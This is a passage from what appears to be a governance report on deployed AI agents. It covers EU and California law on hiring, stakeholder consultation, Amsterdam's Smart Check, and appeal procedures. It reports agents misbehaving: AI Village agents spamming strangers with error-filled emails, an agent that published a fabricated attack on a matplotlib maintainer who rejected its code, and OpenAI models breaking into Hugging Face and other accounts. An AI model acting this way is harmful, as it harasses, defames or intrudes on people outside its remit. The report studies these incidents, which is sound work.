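The rulings still weaken the common assumption that a provider can protect itself with a contract stating that its customer makes every hiring decision, because a court may look at what the software actually does. The provider's possible liability does not protect the employer either, since an applicant may be able to sue both. California's civil rights rules similarly define an employer's agent to include those who carry out tasks such as screening on its behalf, with or without an automated system.

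### From drafting letters to screening applicants

Suppose a furniture company in Austria buys a general-purpose agent in January 2028 to draft letters. The company's lawyer reviews that use and finds little to worry about. In March, a recruiter starts using the agent to write polite rejections to applicants she has already turned down. By May, she is giving it their CVs so the letters can mention something specific, and asking it to summarise each one.

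In June, 200 people apply for one job. The recruiter asks the agent to rank them and interviews the first 20. This works well enough that by September she lets it send rejections to everyone who scores below 60, without looking at their applications herself. The table shows how the law would treat each stage, and how California law would treat the same practices.

| What the agent does | GDPR | EU AI Act | California |
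|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters after the recruiter has decided | Applies, but the use probably needs no full impact assessment | Not high-risk; the general literacy duty applies | Discrimination law covers the recruiter's decision |
| Summarises CVs | The company should check again whether it needs an assessment | Unclear; depends on whether the summaries evaluate applicants | Civil rights rules apply if the summaries help her decide |
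| Ranks applicants for the recruiter | Assessment due before the ranking starts | High-risk | Civil rights rules apply; privacy rules depend on how much she reviews |
| Rejects applicants by score alone | Limits on fully automated decisions apply as well | High-risk | Both sets of rules apply |

The largest change comes in June, when the agent starts ranking job applicants. This is high-risk work under Annex III of the AI Act, which covers systems meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, and ranking applicants is almost certainly profiling.

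The company's role may change at the same moment. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The one sentence the recruiter typed may therefore make the furniture company legally responsible for the agent as its provider. The company would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment that the agent meets the Act's requirements, and it has none of these.

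The amended EU article requires the original provider to cooperate in such cases by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and giving technical access. This does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A company buying a general-purpose agent should look for such a statement, because anyone who repurposes the agent will then have to do so without the provider's help.

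If the recruiter had started ranking applicants in June 2027, before the high-risk rules applied, the company could have argued that its use fell under the exemption for existing systems. That argument would have been uncertain, and it might have held only until the next significant change to the agent. The GDPR and discrimination law would have applied in either year.

Probably nobody at the company would notice the change in June. The agent has the same model, tools and permissions as in January, and it still reads documents and writes text. An allowlist, a spending limit and a check on outgoing email would all allow its actions. IMDA suggests a new review after certain events, such as a modified tool or a new model, but most of them have not occurred. The recruiter doesn't know that the law treats what she asked the agent to do differently, and the lawyer, who knows the law, believes that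 the agent drafts letters.

Detection is more likely in September, because an engineer has to connect the agent to the system that holds the applications. If the engineer must first name the approved purpose, "drafting letters" won't match a request to reject applicants. An applicant rejected at 1:50 in the morning may also ask who read the application.

The company could catch the change earlier by requiring staff to tell the legal team before asking an agent to rank, score or choose between people, a rule they can follow without legal training. Software can help by flagging requests that contain a batch of CVs or words such as "shortlist". It would miss some requests, since the recruiter might write "draft warm replies to the twenty most promising", so someone who knows the approved uses should also read a sample of requests each month. Once the lawyer has decided that screening needs approval,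 the engineers can block the agent from opening applications until approval is granted.

If the monthly sample reveals the ranking in July, the company has to stop the ranking until the assessments are complete. It also has to decide what to do about the 180 people who never got an interview.

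## Engagement with people outside the organisation

Stakeholder engagement means collecting the views of people outside the deploying team and using them in decisions. NIST's framework calls for it under Govern 5, and it can supply facts that the writers of an impact assessment don't have. For example, the 180 applicants who never got an interview at the furniture company had no chance to comment on the agent's ranking before it ruled them out. One of them might have told the company that the agent marks people down for career gaps.

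Companies sometimes call other activities engagement. Public relations is meant to change what outsiders think of a decision, usually after the company has made it. In market research, a company asks people what they would buy, so it has no reason to include a supplier it has dropped. User feedback comes from people who work with the system, such as the office manager who orders the lamps, so it leaves out the vendors who lose the order. Consent is one person's permission for something that affects that person. An applicant may let an agent read her CV because she needs the job, but her permission doesn't settle whether the company should screen applicants this way.

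### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Its eight rungs rank forms of participation by how much power they give to people outside the institution. The examples in the last column apply her rungs to suppliers.

| Arnstein's group | Rung | What outsiders get | Example with suppliers |
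|---|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | A meeting meant to win them over or correct their attitudes | A workshop on why suppliers should welcome the agent |
| Tokenism | Informing | Facts, with no way to respond | An email announcing that an agent will compare quotes |
| Tokenism | Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it will matter | A survey about the quote form |
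| Tokenism | Placation | Seats for a few advisers, whose advice the institution may reject | A supplier panel that meets the purchasing director |
| Citizen power | Partnership | Shared decisions under agreed rules | Ranking criteria that neither the company nor a suppliers' association can change alone |
| Citizen power | Delegated power | The final say over part of the programme | An association that decides whether the agent may reject quotes unaided |
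| Citizen power | Citizen control | Full control | Dairy farmers who own a cooperative and decide how its agent ranks their milk |

Arnstein was writing about poor neighbourhoods and public money. Residents have a stronger claim to govern their own streets than vendors have to govern a customer's purchasing, so a company need not aim for the top rung of her ladder. It does need to be honest about how much influence it is offering, because suppliers who think they are negotiating the criteria and later learn that they were only being asked for their views will be slower to help next time.

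### Who is outside

Customers have a contract with the company and can often switch to a competitor. Suppliers depend on the company for income, so they may hesitate to criticise it. Workers' representatives belong to the company but not to the team deploying the agent, and in many countries they have a legal right to information or consultation. Communities may have no dealings with the company but still be affected by its agents, for example when a delivery agent routes lorries down a village street to save four minutes.

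An agent can also contact people who never chose to deal with it, or take actions that affect them. Older business software mostly changed records inside one organisation, whereas an agent with a browser and an email account can reach anyone whose address it can find, and may choose whom to contact while it is running. Each extra message costs the deployer almost nothing, but every recipient has to spend time on it.

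AI Village, an experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reports that the agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. One agent found the programmer Rob Pike's address in public code records and sent him a long thank-you note, which made him furious. It had written to two other well-known programmers in the previous half hour. Nobody at Sage had chosen Pike as a recipient, so a list of stakeholders drawn up in advance would not have included him.

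Sage then told its agents not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, conceded that the team should probably have done this sooner and that people had reacted more negatively than it predicted. Sage could have tested that prediction by asking a few people who get a lot of unwanted email. A deployer can consult people like those its agent may contact, even if it can't name them yet, and can require staff to approve any first message to a stranger.

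### An agent with no known operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to an issue labelled as a good first task. The project requires any new code to have a person involved who understands it, so Shambaugh closed the request.

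The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and that it presented invented details as fact. He worried less about readers who knew the context than about a future employer's AI system finding the post and treating it as accurate.

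Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible. The agent appeared to use OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers, so no central company could identify the owner or switch the agent off. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described a set-up with minimal supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An anonymous account is hard to check, so it remains uncertain how far a person prompted the attack.

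Large companies can leave outsiders in the same position. Hugging Face did not know at first that the agents in its systems were OpenAI's. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, and OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also broken into a total of four accounts on other services, and that OpenAI said it would notify the owners directly.

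A deployer should put its own name on everything its agent sends or publishes, along with a contact address that a person checks, because outsiders can't take part in the decisions of an organisation they can't identify. The name of the AI model is a poor substitute. AI Village's emails gave the project's web address but carried the name of Anthropic's model Claude, and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with running the experiment.

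### Consulting suppliers about a procurement agent

The company first has to find the suppliers its procurement agent may affect. To reach firms that have stopped bidding, it could compare this year's bidders with those of three years ago and phone some that left. Asking its own buyers what suppliers think would be less reliable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who did not receive welfare benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when researchers rewarded realistic guesses.

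The company should consult these suppliers before it signs a contract for the agent, while it can still change the quote form or drop the idea. NIST's Playbook recommends considering alternatives that don't use AI, so the company should be open to suppliers saying that a buyer should keep ranking the quotes. A sample quote, with an explanation of how the agent would rank it, gives suppliers something specific to comment on, unlike a statement such as "We are using AI to improve purchasing". The owner of a two-person workshop may have twenty minutes for a phone call but no time to read a consultation paper. A trade association could collect comments and remove the names, so that suppliers can criticise a customer safely. The association would have to keep their prices confidential, because competition law restricts what rivals may share.

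Whoever takes the comments should record each one separately. Suppose 37 of 40 suppliers are satisfied and three report that the form rejects any bidder without a warehouse. If the company recorded only that most suppliers were satisfied, the record would be accurate but would omit the three reports, which were the most useful feedback.

The purchasing director then has to accept, reject or test each suggestion and write down why. NIST advises that deployment decisions can take stakeholders' feedback into account but should stay independent of their financial or reputational interests. This is hard to apply to suppliers, because nearly everything they ask for would help them win orders. The director can check the supplier's claim rather than the motive behind it. A complaint about the warehouse field is self-interested, but the director can easily confirm it by opening the form. A request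 that the ranking reward ten years of loyalty may have no basis other than the supplier's wish to keep the contract.

The company should next tell the suppliers what it changed, what it didn't, and why. NIST suggests documenting which views stakeholders shared and how the organisation used them, and much of that record could go into the reply. The company would repeat the exercise after six months of real orders, and again if it changes the form or gives the agent more authority. The second round should include suppliers who lost, because they will have seen effects that nobody could describe before the launch.

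### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted outsiders about Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It only scored applications, so it was not an agent, but the dispute over it is unusually well documented. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, which obtained several versions of the model from the city.

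In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out applications likely to contain serious errors. Investigators could demand an applicant's bank records or visit their home, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

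The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 but did not persuade its members, even after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

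The city's own account, published on Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. Members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud, and they objected to the city using residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also found the model disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score the personal data of about 970 people who had committed no fraud for every 30 who had. However, the city also wanted to catch serious mistakes, so the 3% understates the share of applications the city was looking for.

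The developers removed age and some other variables, and the city continued with the project. In May 2022, tests showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. The team corrected this by giving some past cases less weight in the training data. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a live pilot began in April 2023, with an employee checking the model's results. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications and was again biased, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

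Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. The journalists report that Smart Check flagged more applications than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to investigate. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council later endorsed his decision. The city estimated that the project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

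The Participation Council clearly changed the model's design, but the evidence that it stopped the project is weak. Groot Wassink ended the project 20 months after the council's advice and cited the pilot's results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also recommended ending it that month.

Following the council's advice in 2022 would have saved money and spared applicants the pilot. But the city might not have learned that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, which it found when it tested their decisions for bias while developing Smart Check. Those caseworkers are now doing the job again. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the group had always said the existing system discriminated.

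### Whether consultation lends cover

Critics often object that engagement lends legitimacy to decisions an organisation has already made. The organisation chooses whom to invite, when to ask and what to ask about, and it can later cite the meetings to a regulator or a newspaper. Amsterdam, for example, brought its council a model that had been in development for about two years. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and its own distrust of claimants, but changing the model's variables could not address either problem.

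The council withdrew after six months. The city's account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), has a subtitle about "working with a citizen panel for innovation" and concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. It openly reports that the panel wanted the project stopped, but it still makes that refusal part of a success story about participation, much as the critics would predict.

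Organisations often resist demands from outsiders when they have not invited them. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 disputes in which affected people, campaigners, workers or regulators made specific demands about an AI system. They identified six kinds of resistance:

- denying responsibility;
- denying or playing down the harm;
- restricting who can bring a challenge, or where;
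- defending the system as the right choice;
- withholding information;
- making small or slow concessions.

In one dispute over data centres, confidentiality agreements required by the developer kept elected representatives from giving residents the details. In a separate dispute over Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, Idaho had to replace a formula for setting budgets after a 2017 settlement and still had not finished in 2026.

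Other cases show why late consultation achieves little. Officials in São Paulo defended facial recognition on the metro partly by arguing that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. Google's contract for Project Nimbus, which serves the Israeli government, prevents the company from withdrawing its services, so protests by its employees were unlikely to succeed. A company that signs a three-year contract for an agent before asking suppliers for their views similarly limits its own choices.

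This is indirect evidence about token participation. Pi and colleagues studied open challenges and excluded consultation, co-design and user feedback. They also chose well-documented public disputes, and an organisation that listened early would rarely end up in one. Their sample therefore can't show how often consultation is a sham. It is better evidence of what makes organisations change course. Four disputes, including the one over the algorithm that graded British A-level exams in 2020, ended within a year because the harm was plain, its source was clear and the institution had an easy alternative. In other disputes, well-organised coalitions failed when they had no means of enforcement.

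### Commitments, payment and refusal

An organisation can answer the charge of tokenism by making public commitments before the first meeting. It can state which decisions are still open, when it will reply to each recommendation and what result would stop the deployment. For the procurement agent, the company might promise not to launch if, in a trial, the rate at which small suppliers lose bids is more than five percentage points higher than their prices and delivery times explain. Somebody outside the project should check the result, since Pi and colleagues found that institutions often delay or dilute changes they have agreed to.

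Amsterdam's experience supports this approach. The Smart Check team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct its bias. The council's advice left the city free to continue, but Groot Wassink would have found it hard to justify ignoring that condition after the pilot's results.

Paying outside advisers lets more people take part. City staff and consultants are paid to sit in meetings, but a benefit recipient or a workshop owner gives up time and perhaps income, so an unpaid panel tends to attract people who can afford to attend. Paid advisers may soften their criticism to keep the work, so the fee should be the same whatever they conclude, and an independent body could pay it. A city that pays benefit recipients also has to make sure the fee doesn't reduce their benefits.

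Outsiders have the most influence when they can refuse a deployment, because the organisation can't just record their objection and go ahead. German works councils, which employees elect, have a power close to this. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. An agent that logs what each buyer approves could well fall under this rule.

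A veto has problems of its own. Suppliers could use one to block any agent that exposed them to more competition, the kind of interest NIST wants kept out of the decision. Fifteen council members may not represent all of Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who numbered about 35,000 by the end of 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. If he is right, a veto would have amounted to a ban, which may have been the right outcome.

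A weaker power would avoid some of these problems. The panel's objection could suspend the project until a more senior body, such as a company's board, had considered the objection and published reasons for its decision. In Amsterdam, this could have put Smart Check before the elected city council in spring 2022. Council members did not hear about the pilot until March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

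People whom an agent contacts unprompted can't sit on a panel, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. But the deployer could let anyone end all contact from its agent with a one-word reply, and consider how many people did so when it next decides whether the agent should write to strangers at all.

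## Appeals against what an agent has done

A supplier that loses an order because a procurement agent misread its quote needs an appeal, which is a request that someone with authority reconsider the outcome and change it if it is wrong. Consulting suppliers before launch can improve how the agent treats suppliers in general, but it does little for one that has already lost an order.

Suppose a two-person workshop offers 250 lamps at 14 euros each, but the agent misreads the price as 41 euros and orders from a rival at 16. The order comes to 4,000 euros, which is under the 5,000-euro limit, so no buyer looks at it.

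If the workshop's owner writes that the quote portal is slow and confusing, she is making a complaint, and the company can apologise and fix the portal without reopening the order. An override starts with the company's own staff, for example when a buyer happens to notice the misreading and cancels the order. A technical rollback returns a system to an earlier state. An engineer could use one to remove the purchase order from the database, but the rival would still have its confirmation email and might already have sent a van.

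Algorithmic recourse is advice on what to change to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse assumes the past decision was sound, whereas a person who contests a decision believes it was mistaken. Recourse and contestation also require different information. A rejected job applicant can act on learning that one more internship would have earned an interview, but a claim of discrimination usually rests on something the applicant can't change, such as race or age. The workshop already quoted less than 16 euros, so advising it to do so next time would be useless.

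### Broad and narrow accounts of contestability

Researchers disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. Alfrink and colleagues (2023) use the term broadly to mean human intervention "as part of a procedural relationship" between the people subject to decisions and those who control the system. In their view, it matters throughout a system's life, including its design, and protects against illegitimate and unjust decisions as well as mistaken ones.

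Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, as giving a person information she can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count review, correction and rerunning the procedure as forms of revocation. They define it this way because evidence for using a system on everybody may not help any one person. A test showing that the agent reads 95% of scanned quotes correctly might justify using it, but the workshop can't learn from that test whether its own quote was among the other 5%.

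They also require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The workshop's owner can easily show that her quote said 14 euros, but she can't show that she should have won, because she doesn't know what her rivals offered or how quickly they could deliver.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, concentrate on what should overturn a decision. In their main example, a bank's model uses an applicant's recorded details $\tilde{x}$ to estimate the probability $\hat{p}$ that she will repay a loan. The bank lends if the estimate exceeds a threshold $\tau$ that it has chosen:

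$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The applicant has grounds to contest the result if the bank would have decided differently with her true details and the true probability. She doesn't have to persuade the bank that its threshold is unfair, only that it has misapplied its own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do this:

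- **Wrong details.** The bank has recorded someone else's debt as hers, or the agent has read 14 as 41.
- **Overruling evidence.** A fact that the system never considered would change the result. For example, the workshop has no warehouse, but a logistics firm stores its lamps.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** If 4 of 10 equally well-supported models would have approved the loan, the estimated chance that a refusal or approval from a randomly chosen one is wrong is at least 40%, provided the applicant's details are correct.

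They argue that the usual explanations of a model's output, which describe how the output would change if the input were slightly different, are much weaker evidence. An odd result, such as a higher chance of approval for a larger loan, suggests that the model is wrong about some cases similar to the applicant's, but it may still be right about hers.

Huang and Grote add that an organisation can choose which explanation to give. A company could truthfully tell an applicant that another year's experience would have got him the job, and leave out that being white would have done so too. Both papers therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. This would need adapting for a procurement agent, because a supplier could keep lowering a test quote until it won and so discover its rivals' prices. The supplier could instead choose the tests and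 let the reviewer run them.

The narrow definitions are more useful for deciding what an appeal file should contain than for deciding who has to read it. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. Appeals also can't settle every dispute that the broad account covers. Pi and colleagues found challengers who objected to particular uses of AI however well the system performed. If a supplier thinks no agent should choose between small firms, a review of one lamp order won't address that objection.

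### The workshop's appeal, step by step

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people are more likely to accept an AI system's authority if they can get a "credible second look" at its decisions. Abiri draws on research into why people accept rulings that go against them, but does not test a procedure of his own. NIST's framework calls for a route to appeal under Measure 3.3 and for "appeal and override" under Manage 4.1, but leaves the details to the deployer. Abiri's proposals supply much of that detail.

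The workshop's owner first needs notice. When the agent places the order, the company should tell every bidder that an agent compared the quotes, that it chose another supplier, and how to appeal and by when. The notice should include a case number. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that without notice and some identifier for the action, an outsider can't locate the process to contest.

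The notice also has to give a contact point staffed by a person. Using it shouldn't require an account on the procurement system, since a supplier the agent has wrongly locked out would not have one. A phone number helps people who find it hard to put a case in writing.

The owner also needs a specific reason for the decision. If she is told "Your price of 41 euros per lamp was the highest of three", she can see the mistake in seconds, which she couldn't do from "We chose a supplier that better fits our needs". She doesn't need the whole log, which contains her rivals' prices and perhaps employees' messages. That should go to the reviewer, along with the original scan, the figure that the agent extracted, and the version of the ranking rules in force that day. Shi and DiFranzo recommend tying what each person sees to the same action record, so that a later explanation can't differ from what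 happened.

The reviewer should be independent of the first decision. A buyer who relies on the agent every day has a reason to defend it, so someone in finance would be a better choice or, at a small firm, an outside accountant. Independence also depends on what the reviewer reads. Someone who sees only the agent's summary will see that 41 is more than 16 and uphold the order. Running the same agent again on the same extracted figure would repeat the mistake.

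Abiri wants deadlines to be short and public, and does not want silence to count as refusal. The company might allow ten working days for a full answer but only one to decide whether to hold the order, because the lamps might ship in three days and a correct answer after that is of little use. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the company could automatically hold the order, if it still can, and send the case to the purchasing director.

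The reviewer needs the power to reverse the result, not just to recommend a reversal. Reversal is more complicated here than for a refused loan, because the rival did nothing wrong and now has a contract. Cancelling it might cost the company money and would harm another small firm. Suppliers' contracts could deal with this in advance by making small orders provisional until the appeal period ends.

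If the lamps have already arrived, the company can only offer redress. It could correct the workshop's record, apologise, and pay for the time the owner spent on the quote and the appeal. Promising her the next order would be less fair, since other suppliers may make better offers. Correcting the record matters because an agent that has listed the workshop as expensive may leave it off future shortlists.

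The last step is to correct similar cases. The company should find every scanned quote the agent has read since launch. If there were 620 and the agent misread one in twenty, 31 were wrong, and perhaps 9 of those errors changed who won. The company should write to those 9 suppliers, whether or not they appealed, and repair the document reader before it handles another quote. Abiri also recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. In this case, the company could publish totals and causes without naming anyone.

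Any of these steps can be a formality. Abiri warns against reviews whose scope the provider can narrow at will and appeals that never lead to a visible change. If a company reversed ten decisions because of the same misread digit but didn't fix the document reader, that would suggest it handles appeals separately from engineering.

### Legal rights to contest and to an explanation

The workshop's owner may have no legal right to most of this. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, reproduced in a note on *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that an organisation makes on the basis of a contract or the person's explicit consent. It gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide its own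 safeguards.

Only individuals have this right, so a workshop that is a limited company can't use it. An owner who trades under her own name might be able to, but she would have to show that losing a 3,500-euro order affected her about as seriously as a legal decision would. A person has a much easier case if an agent refuses them a loan or a job.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly in the OQ case in December 2023. A bank had refused OQ a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, adds that a person's involvement at the bank takes a case outside Article 22 only if that person really deliberates. A buyer who approves 200 orders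 an hour would probably not meet that test.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed the credit of a woman known as CK. The court held that the explanation had to cover the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* reports that the court considered this necessary for CK to contest the result effectively. Companies can still protect trade secrets, but according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, they must give the disputed material to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

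Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly, arguing that it already gives people a right to see and correct the details used, test alternatives and submit new evidence. This is a scholarly interpretation, and the two rulings do not go that far.

The right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) does not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision, although people make mistakes too. A company that copied this limit into its own procedure would refuse to hear appeals in the cases where it had taken more care, which would be hard to explain to the people affected.

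Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids that problem because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including decisions that a person makes. An affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Job applicants could therefore use it, but the workshop could not, because Annex III doesn't include ranking suppliers. The article gives a right to an explanation but not to a review or a reversal.

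It is not entirely clear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so an applicant could argue that the right already exists. A deployer could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, but giving the explanation now would cost the deployer less than litigating the point.

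In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires remedies or appeals for high-impact AI, but only from federal agencies.

### Hundreds of steps and one decision

These rights depend on somebody being able to identify a decision. When a human buyer chooses a quote, the decision is obvious, but an agent might take 240 steps to make the same purchase. Suppose it misreads the workshop's price at step 31, ranks the suppliers at step 190 and creates the order at step 236. An appeal limited to the order, or even to the ranking, could fail because both followed correctly from the misread price.

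The SCHUFA ruling supports looking further back, since the court treated an early score as the decision when the later decision relied heavily on it. But that case involved two organisations and a single number, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat step 31 inside one company's agent the same way.

A deployer can avoid the question by defining a decision by its effect on outsiders. Any action that changes what an outsider receives, owes or may do would count as one decision, and an appeal against it would cover every step that contributed. The deployer would have to mark such actions in advance because, as Shi and DiFranzo note, a browser can register a button labelled "submit" without any sign that pressing it starts a formal process.

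They propose following each consequential action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The weakest connection between stages limits how well the whole process works. For the lamp order, the company might have a perfect trace and a willing reviewer, but no record of which version of the ranking rules the agent applied.

An agent can also affect people by failing to do something. If it stops searching after ten catalogues and never opens the workshop's quote, the log contains no rejection to appeal against. Notifying every bidder when an order closes would solve this for suppliers who sent a quote, but not for those the agent never invited.

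Small effects can also add up. A supplier might lose forty orders in a year because the ranking slightly favours firms with more past sales. A reviewer would call the margin on each order reasonable, so no single appeal would succeed. The procedure should therefore let a supplier, or a trade association on behalf of several, contest a series of outcomes together.

### Recovery and appeals in public documentation

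Shi and DiFranzo examined how much public documents reveal about these stages. They selected 63 items published since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other documents, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each had to describe a system that could do more than answer a single prompt, mention at least one mechanism between the model and its actions, and give enough detail to assess at least two functions. Because they chose items with a lot of this detail, the sample does not represent agents in general.

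One person coded each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. "Present" required explicit evidence. For recovery, this meant evidence of a way to undo, pause, compensate for or repair an effect outside the system, so retrying the task didn't count. For contestability, it meant evidence of a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review was at best partial.

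| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Each row that adds up to 62 leaves out one item to which the function did not apply. The only clear case of contestability came from general work on contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues, which did not describe a running agent. Without it, there would be no clear cases for agents. Thirty of the same documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users, and 15 did so in part.

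This evidence covers only documents, and the companies behind them may have appeal procedures that they don't publish. A research paper that tests whether an agent can book a flight also has little reason to describe an appeals process, because the test involves no real passengers. The study had no second coder, so it is unclear whether another person would have drawn the line between "partial" and "present" in the same place. But the gap is large enough that moderate disagreement over coding would not close it. A deployer that bases its appeals procedure on published agent designs will find plenty about logs but almost nothing about how to handle an outsider's objection.

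### What 1,000 appeals can correct

Even a good appeals procedure corrects only the mistakes that people appeal. For example, an insurer's agent might refuse 20,000 small claims a month, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of those claimants appeal, and those wrongly refused are no more likely to appeal than the rest, the insurer receives 1,000 appeals, of which only 100 concern errors. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 1,900 errors remain.

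Reviewing about 1,000 appeals at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, roughly what two full-time employees work in a month. About 300 of those hours are spent on refusals that were correct.

The insurer's reversal rate in this example is 10%, the same as its error rate, but only because people appealed at the same rate in both groups. In general, if $e$ is the share of refusals that are wrong, and $a_w$ and $a_r$ are the appeal rates among wrongly and rightly refused people, then

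$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

Suppose better reasons in the refusal letters help people recognise mistakes, so that 20% of people who were wrongly refused appeal, compared with only 2% of those rightly refused. The insurer gets 400 justified appeals and 360 unjustified ones. It reverses 53% of the refusals appealed, although the agent is no worse than before. The review work falls to about 253 hours, and 1,600 errors remain uncorrected instead of 1,900.

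A much worse agent could produce the same figures, so nobody could distinguish the two agents using the appeals alone. If 8,000 of the 20,000 refusals were wrong, and 5% of those wrongly refused and 3% of those correctly refused appealed, the insurer would again see 760 appeals and 400 reversals.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The uncertainty can be wide, as figures from Medicare Advantage show. These private insurance plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

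About four in five appealed refusals were reversed, but the error rate across all refusals is unknown because nobody reviewed the 88.3% that went unappealed. The reversals amount to 9.6% of all refusals. The share of all refusals that would fail on review could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The 2022 report estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure and the reversal rate come from different years and use different standards, so they are not strictly comparable, but they are far enough apart to show that using the reversal rate as an error rate would be misleading.

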